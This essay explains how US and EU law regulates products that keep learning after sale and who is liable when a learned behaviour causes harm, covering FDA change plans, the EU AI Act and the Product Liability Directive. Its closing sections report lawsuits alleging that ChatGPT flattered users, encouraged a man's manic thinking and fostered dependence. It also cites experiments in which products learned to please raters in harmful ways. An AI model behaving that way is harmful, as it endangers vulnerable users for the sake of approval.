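The plan starts with a **description of modifications**. The FDA wants a short list of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, such as retraining on more data of the same kind or supporting another model of camera. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software will apply the changes automatically, and whether every copy will change in the same way. A plan can let one hospital's copy adapt to that hospital's patients if the manufacturer explains which local conditions justify the difference. All changes must keep the device within its intended use.

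For each change, the **modification protocol** describes how the manufacturer will collect and manage data, retrain the model, test the result, release the update, and inform users. The manufacturer has to keep test data separate from training data and set the pass mark in advance. It compares each new version with both the original device and the latest modified version to guard against gradual decline. If a new version fails and the manufacturer can't trace the failure to something unrelated to the plan, it must record the failure and must not release the change.

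Finally, the **impact assessment** covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. Suppose a manufacturer plans to support a cheaper camera and to retrain the model on more pictures. Each change might be harmless alone, but retraining on blurry pictures from the cheaper camera could make the software worse for everyone.

If a manufacturer departs from its plan when changing a device, the FDA generally treats the device as "adulterated and misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell, and can ask a court to have it seized. These sanctions are much stronger than any a company faces for ignoring its own release checklist.

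### An alarm in intensive care

One of the guidance's hypothetical examples is software that reads heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen from a patient monitor in intensive care and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. Nurses learn to ignore the alarm if it is false too often, so the plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The false-alarm rate must fall significantly, and sensitivity, the share of unstable patients the software catches, must stay within a fixed margin of the original device's.

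The guidance leaves the figures blank. Suppose the original model caught 90% of unstable patients and the plan allows a loss of at most two percentage points. The manufacturer retrains the model and tests it on 200 new cases, of which it catches 180, again 90%. The update would still fail, because with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 94%, and the true figure could easily be below 88%. If the model caught 810 of 900 cases, the interval would start just above 88% (treating the original 90% as exact), and the update would pass. The manufacturer could then update the labelling, tell users and release the new version without asking the FDA.

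In the second version of the story, retraining doesn't reduce false alarms or improve sensitivity, but the model turns out to predict instability before it begins. This would be very useful to a hospital, and the manufacturer wants to advertise it. To do so, the manufacturer needs a new application, because the plan contained no method for testing such predictions.

A manufacturer may also have to apply again if it makes a planned change in a different way from the one the plan described. In another example, the manufacturer of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains its model for patients with a particular condition, as planned, but has to use a different standard for deciding which answers are correct. It must therefore apply again.

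*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The updated version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. The developers also made sure that no patient's data was in both the training set and the test set, and checked that the new version was no worse than the previous one for subgroups of patients. Fibresolve is a locked device, which means it does not learn from use, so its developers made this change themselves.

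### How many manufacturers use plans?

Few AI devices authorised by the FDA have a predetermined change control plan so far. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, examined AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of the 794 devices, 43 (5.4%) had an authorised plan, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices in all, mostly for radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service.

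Use of these plans may be growing. *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, found that the records for 12 of the 86 AI authorisations between April and June 2026 (14%) mentioned a plan. But that is a single quarter, and a record can mention a plan that was not authorised.

Dabek and colleagues call the low figure a possible missed opportunity and say that the barriers remain unidentified. One reason may be that manufacturers can instead use the "Special 510(k)", a shorter procedure for certain changes to a company's own device. In the same quarter, 12 devices came through this route, and Innolitics found that the applications included changes to model outputs and patient populations. A manufacturer that can get a change reviewed quickly when it is needed has less reason to design the tests for it years ahead.

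The public often can't see what a plan allows. Only 72% of the 43 plans had public documents that reported the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and a plan for notifying users. About a quarter didn't report how users would be told about changes, information a doctor needs to avoid update opacity.

### Has the FDA authorised a device that learns by itself?

The 2019 proposal was meant to make room for adaptive devices. Hogan Lovells' *An intelligent approach for regulating medical device AI* (2019) noted that the FDA had not yet authorised any that learned continuously. In November 2024, Jessica Paulsen, an FDA digital health official, told an advisory committee that the agency had still not authorised any adaptive AI devices, Healthcare Dive reported.

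It is unclear whether this was still true in December 2026. The FDA does not appear to have announced that it has authorised a device that learns in use, but its public list of AI devices doesn't record which ones do. According to McGuireWoods, the company UpDoc announced on 25 June 2026 that it had received clearance for what it called the first medical software built on large language models that patients use directly. This doesn't show that the FDA has authorised a device that learns in use, because a language model can keep the same parameters for as long as it is on sale.

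In its guidance, the FDA says it will consider plans for automatic learning and suggests that manufacturers limit how far automatic updates can go. But *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that a plan is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning". In practice, manufacturers seem to have used plans mainly to retrain and release new versions more easily. A device with such a plan is closer to a finished product with frequent updates than to Netflix's artwork.

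Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, thinks the FDA has already conceded too much. Kim objects more broadly to the agency's shift from testing devices before sale to monitoring them afterwards, despite its poor record of catching problems that way. Kim also objects that 96% of AI devices came through the 510(k) pathway, which was designed to spare manufacturers much of the testing. Kim would consider regulating medical AI as a drug or setting up a separate centre for it.

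The complaint about surveillance partly applies to plans, because the FDA sees the tests in advance but not the results before each release. However, the manufacturer still has to run and pass those tests, which weakens the complaint. Moving AI to the drug regulators wouldn't settle how to handle products that keep learning, because those regulators also approve products with a fixed composition. In its 2026 funding legislation, Congress told the FDA to report on whether it needs new powers to monitor AI devices in use.

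### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act covers many products besides medical devices. Its strictest duties apply to *high-risk* systems, including software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or marks exams. Before selling such a system, the *provider*, usually its developer, must complete a *conformity assessment* to show that the system meets requirements such as those on accuracy, data quality and human oversight.

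Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation.

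Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and retrains itself every week on whom its customers hired. The documentation states that retraining may change how much each qualification counts, as long as accuracy stays above 85% and the software recommends men and women at rates within five percentage points of each other.

| What happens | Is a new assessment needed? |
|---|---|
| A welding certificate starts to count for more, and both measures stay within their limits | No, the provider planned for this |
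| The gap between men and women reaches 12 points | Probably, because the change is outside the plan and is likely to affect compliance |
| An engineer changes the colour of the display | No, since neither compliance nor purpose is affected |
| The company starts selling the software for deciding whom to promote | Yes, the purpose has changed |

In the second row, software that updates itself would already be using the new ranking by the time the provider learned that the change required a new assessment. With a manually updated product, an engineer who saw the 12-point gap in testing could keep the new version from customers.

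Article 72 therefore matters more for a system that learns. It requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, and to check that the system still meets the requirements. The provider will often depend on its customers for this data. The seller of the ranking software can see what the software recommends, but only employers can find out who is good at the job, and that may take them a year.

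Article 15(4) of the Act requires developers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, feedback loops in which a learning system trains on the results of its own bias. Suppose applicants from two colleges are equally good, and 30% of those interviewed from either get the job. The software recommends interviewing 60 people from the first college and 40 from the second, so employers hire 18 and 12. If it learns from the number of people hired, the first college looks 50% better, and the software will keep favouring it. Developers could have it learn from hires per interview instead, for the same reason that Netflix divides each picture's plays by the probability of showing it.

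### How the two laws differ

The American law is stricter about the plan, though the two laws look similar. The FDA reviews the plan before the product goes on sale and can reject it for being vague. Under the AI Act, providers assess their own products for most high-risk uses, including recruitment, so they also decide how broad the list of permitted changes should be. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how much detail is required. A provider could be tempted to write that retraining "may improve performance", which would cover almost any change.

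An outside body usually helps assess AI that is part of a product already requiring outside assessment, as many medical devices do. But manufacturers of these devices face uncertainty about updates, because the EU AI Act's concept of "substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in EU medical device law. An update could count as a major change under one law but not the other.

The European rules have not yet been tested in practice. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Ferrario and Hatherley suggest companies could voluntarily adopt the same approach for other AI systems. A shop's AI assistant isn't a high-risk system, for example, but its maker could write down in advance what it may learn.

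### Robots that may learn and aircraft that may not

The EU's new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, uses the term "self-evolving behaviour" for machines that change through machine learning. If such behaviour performs a safety function, such as stopping a robot arm when a worker comes near, an independent body must assess it, whereas manufacturers can assess many other machines themselves.

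The Regulation also limits what a machine may learn. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. As part of the risk assessment, the manufacturer sets limits for the safety functions. Learning must not change the machine's rules in ways that could create a hazard. The machine must record data on safety-related decisions, and people must be able to correct it at all times.

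For example, a warehouse robot could learn a faster way to stack boxes without anyone listing the new movements in advance, but it couldn't learn to save time by reaching across the walkway. This design gives the algorithm more freedom than a list of permitted changes, because it limits where the robot can go rather than how it gets there. Like an Airbnb host's price range, the boundary protects people only from the dangers it covers.

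Aviation rules are stricter and, at least for now, exclude products that learn in service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that developers train and freeze before approval, but not models that learn in operation. An airline's data can still help improve the software, but engineers have to train a new version and get it approved.

Aviation developers establish safety by tracing each requirement through the design to tests of the exact software that will fly. If the software then changes itself, those tests no longer show that it is safe. Monitoring can't replace them, because the worst failures must be extremely rare. For large airliners, the usual target is less than one crash-causing failure per billion flight hours. Being 95% confident of that from experience alone would require about three billion flight hours without such a failure,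 which would take 3,000 years for a fleet that flew a million hours a year.

| Rule | Changes allowed without a new review | Who checks the limits before use |
|---|---|---|
| US device plan | Those that the plan lists, if they pass its tests | The FDA |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Those that the provider documented in advance | Often only the provider |
| EU machinery, learned safety functions | Learning within the limits from the risk assessment | An independent body |
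| European aviation guidance | None through learning in service | The aviation authority approves each frozen version |

Software that chooses thumbnails doesn't need aviation's standard. A total ban on learning after approval makes the most sense where one failure could kill many people and failures are too rare to learn from. Many medical devices fall between these two cases.

### Can a plan allow for the unexpected?

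The main objection to advance plans is that they permit only changes that somebody foresaw, while the appeal of a learning product is that it may find something its designers missed. In the intensive care example, the plan didn't cover the most valuable result of retraining.

Defenders of plans can reply that plans are meant to do this. A regulator can't judge whether a change is safe without knowing what it is, and the statute refers only to "planned changes". The manufacturer can still sell the software that predicts instability, but it first has to show that the predictions are good enough for doctors to act on, as it would have had to for a new device. Some patients may miss out on a good prediction because of the delay, but without the review, others might get treatment they didn't need because of a bad one.

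I find that reply convincing for new abilities and new uses, but it leaves a harder problem.

 

A manufacturer can plan to retrain a product on new data without being able to foresee all the effects. Suppose the retrained alarm still catches 90% of unstable patients and gives fewer false alarms, but goes off ten minutes later than before. It would pass every test in the plan, because the tests measured whether the software caught each patient, not how soon. In this respect, advance plans may be too permissive. The best protection is to include guardrail metrics, such as the timing of alarms, and to keep monitoring after release.

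Like repeated testing, plans work much better for narrow products. A manufacturer can describe in a few pages the important ways an alarm might change, but no one could do the same for a general-purpose assistant. The assistant's maker could still promise firm limits on particular actions, as the Machinery Regulation requires for robots.

### Products that need no approval

Most of the learning products that people use every day normally need no regulator's approval before release in the US or the EU. These include social media feeds, video recommendations, shopping and rental prices, phone keyboards, coding assistants and general chatbots with memory. Their makers still have to obey other laws, such as those on consumer protection and manipulation.

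Some health software is exempt too. US law doesn't count software as a medical device if it only encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with diagnosing or treating disease, according to the Congressional Research Service. The law also excludes some software that advises doctors, if they can independently review the reasons for its recommendations. An app that learns when its user sleeps best can therefore change every night without the FDA's involvement, but it becomes a device if its maker offers it for diagnosing sleep apnoea. Its status depends on the purpose for which the maker offers it, not on whether it learns or how much people rely on it. The FDA has recently taken a somewhat more relaxed approach to both kinds of software, according to the same brief.

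Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess the risks their services pose to society at least once a year, and also before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They don't need permission to introduce the feature. The rule also works better for features launched on a particular day than for changes a system learns over time. If a feed gradually comes to favour angrier posts because people respond to them, the platform hasn't introduced a feature, so the change might not be assessed for up to a year.

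## Who is responsible when a learned behaviour causes harm?

Approval rules and yearly risk assessments will miss some harmful changes, and someone must then be held responsible for the harm. It is usually easy to decide who when a product doesn't change after sale. If a ladder breaks in normal use, the maker is responsible, and if a user stands it on ice, the user is. It is harder to decide when a product injures someone because of behaviour it learned after sale that nobody designed.

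For example, a company sells gyms a coaching app that sets the weights each member lifts. Each gym's copy learns separately from members' ratings. At one gym, most ratings come from competitive lifters who enjoy big increases. That gym's copy is the only one that learns to raise everyone's weights quickly, and a beginner called Nina injures her back.

### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that in cases like this there may be nobody whom it is fair to hold responsible. He made no general distinction between moral and legal responsibility. His argument has five steps:

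1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, someone has this control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do. The operator answers for the results if the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer answers if it doesn't.
3. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules after sale, in response to people and situations that its maker can't predict.
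4. Neither the maker nor the operator can therefore predict or prevent a particular harmful action.
5. It would be unjust to hold either of them responsible for that action.

A candle shows how the second step works. If someone burns down his house while using a candle normally, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Nina's gym can't rely on familiar behaviour in the same way, because the app no longer behaves as it did when the gym bought it.

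Matthias supported the third step by pointing out that tests of a neural network go out of date if it keeps learning, and that mistakes are part of learning by trial and error. One of his examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The maker may be able to prove that the average waiting time will approach the best possible, but not that the lift will come for this particular passenger. Matthias thought society would not give up such machines, so morality and law would have to address the gap.

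Later evidence, such as Shao and colleagues' experiment with the customer-service agent, supports the third step. The move from the fourth step to the fifth is much weaker, because a company can have a good deal of control over a risk even if it could not have predicted a particular injury.

### Responsibility for releasing the product

One reply is that a company is responsible for choosing to release a product that will change. The makers of the coaching app could have known that an app rewarded with ratings would move towards whatever its most active raters enjoy, even though they couldn't have known what it would tell Nina to lift.

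Suppose the company had simulated 1,000 gyms before release, and the app had developed the habit in 3 of them. The company should then expect the habit in about 30 of the 10,000 real gyms that are its customers. It can't tell which 30, but it can limit increases to, say, 5% a week at every gym. If it releases the app without such a limit, it has knowingly exposed people to a risk that it could easily have reduced.

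Matthias anticipated part of this reply. He dismissed statistical knowledge because knowing that 97% of lifts perform close to their best doesn't guarantee that a particular lift will. That is true, but people can be responsible for taking a risk without knowing how it will turn out. He also conceded in a footnote that a maker might be responsible for selling the lifts if the manual didn't warn properly of the dangers. He called this a different point and added that there might have been no safe alternative to sell, though there was one for the coaching app.

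This reply works only for harms of a foreseeable kind. If the company had tested the app, limited the increases and watched for injuries, and the app had still learned a harmful behaviour that nobody had seen before, releasing it would have been reasonable. It would then be unfair to blame the engineers, although the company might still owe Nina compensation.

### Designing for meaningful human control

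Another reply is that engineers can design a system so that people keep enough control to be responsible for it. The phrase *meaningful human control* comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, turned it into two requirements:

- **Tracking.** The system responds to the moral reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
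- **Tracing.** It is always possible to trace what the system did to at least one person involved in its design or use.

They built on a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who also inspired Matthias's idea of control. In this theory, control depends on whether the process behind an action responds to reasons. A person therefore doesn't have to choose or predict every movement of a machine to control it in this sense.

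The coaching app fails the tracking requirement. Nina's trainer would give her lighter weights because she is inexperienced, but the app learned to respond to ratings instead. Engineers could correct this by setting lower limits for beginners or by reducing the weights whenever a member reports pain. To meet the tracing requirement, the company would need someone, perhaps the product manager, who understands how ratings change the app and accepts responsibility for the results.

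Asking a trainer to approve each programme would not necessarily solve the problem. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that having a person "in the loop" isn't sufficient, for instance if the person's only task is to press a button whenever a light comes on. A trainer who approves 200 programmes a day without time to read them is in a similar position. Blaming him for Nina's injury would be unfair and would draw attention away from the people who designed the process.

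These requirements are harder to meet when a product keeps learning. An app can pass the tracking test at release and fail it six months later at a single gym, so engineers also need fixed limits and monitoring. The idea is too vague for a court to apply directly. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) reports that it remains mainly academic and has no generally accepted definition.

### Four gaps or none?

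In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias dealt with only one of several problems, because "responsibility" has more than one meaning.

| Gap | What is missing | In Nina's case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Nobody meant to overload beginners, and perhaps nobody foresaw it |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions and reasons to one another | The trainer can't tell Nina why her weights went up |
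| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to citizens | No gap at a private gym, but there could be one if a public hospital used the app |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to carry it out | The engineers watched the ratings, and nobody had the job of watching for injuries |

This distinction is useful because the gaps need different remedies. If the app recorded the reason for every increase, the trainer could explain the increases to Nina, but the record wouldn't make anyone blameworthy. Compensation would pay for her treatment but wouldn't give her an explanation. The lack of active responsibility matters most here, because the company could have put someone in charge of tracking injuries before anyone got hurt.

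Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that the culpability gap existed before learning machines. In large organisations, so many people contribute to a decision that it can be impossible to blame any of them, which is known as the problem of many hands. One engineer may have chosen the app's reward, another may have built the rating screen, and a manager who knew little about either may have approved the release.

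Some philosophers deny that there is a new responsibility gap, a view that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call *deflationism*. On a simple version of this view, if someone was careless, that person is to blame, and if everyone took proper care, the injury was an accident. Matthias himself accepted that some accidents are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth loses a Mars vehicle because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay, society bears the loss. It isn't obvious why an injury caused by a learned behaviour should be different.

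Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that if people who build and run AI systems can regularly escape blame, they have less reason to prevent harm, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. They also warn that victims may look for a scapegoat. These are good reasons to keep accidents rare and to compensate victims, but they don't show that someone must be to blame for each accident.

For the coaching app, the deflationist view is mostly right. If the company knew the risk but set no limit on increases, it was careless. If it took every reasonable precaution, what happened to Nina was an accident, and the company or its insurer can pay for it. In practice, it is hard to find out which of these happened, especially if the company kept no record of how the gym's copy of the app changed.

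### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The law can compensate Nina without deciding whether anyone is to blame. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the manufacturer of a defective product must pay for the damage the product causes, even if the manufacturer was careful. The Directive counts software as a product. According to the explanatory recitals at its start, this includes software used over the internet.

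A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Article 7 requires courts to consider, among other things, how any ability to keep learning or acquire new features affects the product. The recitals go further, stating that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This is close to the view that a company is responsible for its decision to release such a product.

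Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when they put the product on the market. This defence would have helped most makers of learning products, because a learned habit develops later. Article 11 removes the defence if the defect is due to software within the manufacturer's control, or to the lack of a safety update within its control. Under Article 4, being able to supply updates counts as control. The coaching app's maker can update the app at any time, so it can't use the defence.

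The defence could still matter for a product that learns offline and that its maker can no longer update. The maker might argue that the habit developed after sale. An injured person could answer that the product was defective from the start, because no limit kept it from learning such a habit.

Another defence resembles Matthias's argument. A manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge when it put the product on the market or while the product was within its control. It can't rely on its own ignorance of that knowledge. Researchers have published experiments in which products learned to please raters in harmful ways, so the coaching app's maker would probably struggle to prove this defence. Article 18 also allows countries to restrict or exclude it.

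The Directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used only for work, and loss of data that isn't used for work. Matthias also imagined a robot pet that learns to gallop to save its battery and runs into a child. The child could claim compensation under the Directive. But the executive who missed his meeting would have to rely on other laws, as would an Airbnb host who lost money because a pricing tool had learned to set prices too low, or a job applicant whom machine-learning software unfairly ranked last.

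### When do the new rules apply?

The Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Until a correction in May 2026, the text read "after 9 December". The 1985 Directive covers only products from before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched on 9 December itself.

EU countries have until the same date to pass the necessary national laws, and some may miss it. If a country is late, an injured person generally can't rely on the Directive itself in a claim against a company, but the courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

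The older rules still cover products that were already on the market, which could include an app that a gym has used since 2025. But according to the recitals, a product that is substantially modified by continuous learning counts as newly placed on the market at the time of the modification. Unless other safety rules set the threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk. An app whose coaching gradually went from cautious to aggressive might meet both conditions, but it would be hard to say on which day it did.

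### Who pays when several people shaped the learning?

| Who shaped the habit | How | Who probably pays Nina |
|---|---|---|
| The maker | It rewarded ratings and set no limit on increases | The maker |
| The gym, using the app as intended | Its staff gave big increases high ratings | The maker, and perhaps also the gym under national negligence law |
| The gym, by altering the app | It removed a limit without permission and retrained the app | The gym, which probably now counts as a manufacturer, and also the maker if the original app was defective |
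| Other members | They rated big increases highly | The maker |
| Nina | She claimed five years' experience to get heavier weights | The maker, but the court may reduce or refuse compensation |

The maker usually pays, even when other people taught the app the harmful behaviour, because under Article 13 a third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce what an injured person can claim. Only fault by the injured person, or by someone they are responsible for, can reduce it. If Nina lost €40,000 and the court judged her 25% at fault, it might award her €30,000. Giving honest ratings wouldn't normally count as fault, since the app prompted users for them.

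When both the maker and the gym are liable under the Directive, Nina can claim the whole amount from either. They can then divide the cost between themselves, for example according to their contract. But no contract, including any terms Nina accepted when she installed the app, can limit what they owe her under the Directive.

Gyms might find this rule convenient, but makers may think it unfair to pay for what one gym's members taught the app. The best argument for the rule is that the maker decided how much ratings could change the weights, and can spread the cost across all its gyms. If 30 of its 10,000 gyms each had one injury costing €40,000, the total would be €1.2 million, or €120 per gym. A flat charge would make careful gyms pay for careless ones, so the maker might reasonably charge more to gyms that turn off its safety features.

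### Proving what the product had learned

By the time Nina sues, the app may have changed again. She still has to prove that it was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but the Directive makes this easier. If she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the app was defective.

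Courts must also presume a defect, or its link to the damage, if the injured person shows that it is likely but proving it is excessively difficult, for instance because of technical complexity. The maker can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

The duty to disclose applies only to evidence the company has. A company that never saved the version Nina used can't hand it over, so the court would have to decide whether the remaining evidence made a defect likely. Poor records could help a company in some cases and hurt it in others. A maker who wants to show that the app behaved properly would be wise to keep old versions and a log of what caused each change.

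### American verdicts on fixed features

In the United States, people who say social media or chatbots harmed them have sued under state laws on negligence and defective products. The best-known verdict so far concerns features that don't learn.

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a young woman known as K.G.M., who said she became addicted to social media as a child. A finding of negligence differs from a finding that a product is defective, which doesn't depend on how careful its maker was. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July. According to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for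 Big Tech'* (2026), a New Mexico jury decided a separate case against Meta the day before the Los Angeles verdict.

K.G.M.'s lawyers concentrated on features such as autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online companies from liability for what other people post. Autoplay is part of the company's own design, but a claim about what a feed has learned to recommend comes closer to blaming the company for the posts. Both companies raised Section 230 throughout the trial, and the appeals may clarify how far it protects them.

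Other social media cases have been settled. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures, which ended a federal trial and settled claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). In Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*, the agreement that the federal judge approved covers 29 states, perhaps because the others had sued elsewhere.

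A second Los Angeles trial was due to begin in the autumn. The two plaintiffs objected to endless scrolling and to Snapstreaks, which count how many days in a row two Snapchat users have sent each other pictures (CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*). During jury selection, Meta settled with one plaintiff, an 18-year-old from Mississippi (*Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap*, 2026). Snap settled with both on 2 November (Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*), so the jury never decided whether these features were defective.

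### Chatbot cases

Section 230 probably protects chatbot makers less, because their own models write the answers. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims over her son's death against the company behind Character.AI, an app for chatting with artificial characters. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the case.

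OpenAI faces many more claims. One mother blames ChatGPT's design for her daughter's death (CBS News, *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*). In July a disabled man with bipolar disorder sued over GPT-4o, which he says encouraged his manic thinking before he attempted suicide (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*). In October Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three negligence suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. The same week, eight state attorneys general filed coordinated but separate suits, and many of their claims resemble those Meta had just settled (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). These are allegations, and none of the cases appears to have reached a verdict by early December 2026.

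The features at issue in these American cases differ in how much they have to do with learning in use:

| Feature | Does it learn in use? |
|---|---|
| Autoplay, endless scrolling, Snapstreaks | No, the company's designers chose them |
| GPT-4o's tendency to flatter | Not after release, though OpenAI had trained one update partly on users' ratings |
| ChatGPT's memory | Yes, it stores information about each user |
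| The ranking of a social media feed | Yes, but K.G.M.'s lawyers focused on other features |

ChatGPT's memory is the closest parallel to the coaching app. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They listed ChatGPT's persistent memory among the features they said were designed to make users dependent. But their complaint is mainly about OpenAI's decision to build such a feature, not about a habit that one copy of ChatGPT picked up by chance.

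Under the usual American rule, a product must have been defective when it left the seller, and the coaching app was harmless at that point. An American court would therefore face a question that Article 11 largely settles in the EU. Nina's lawyers would probably argue that the app was defective from the start because it had the reward without the limit. They could also sue for negligence over what the company failed to do afterwards, such as checking for injuries. A limit of 5% a week would be easy to present to a jury as a safer design. It would be much harder to show what a feed should have learned instead, or that a teenager would have been better off if it had.
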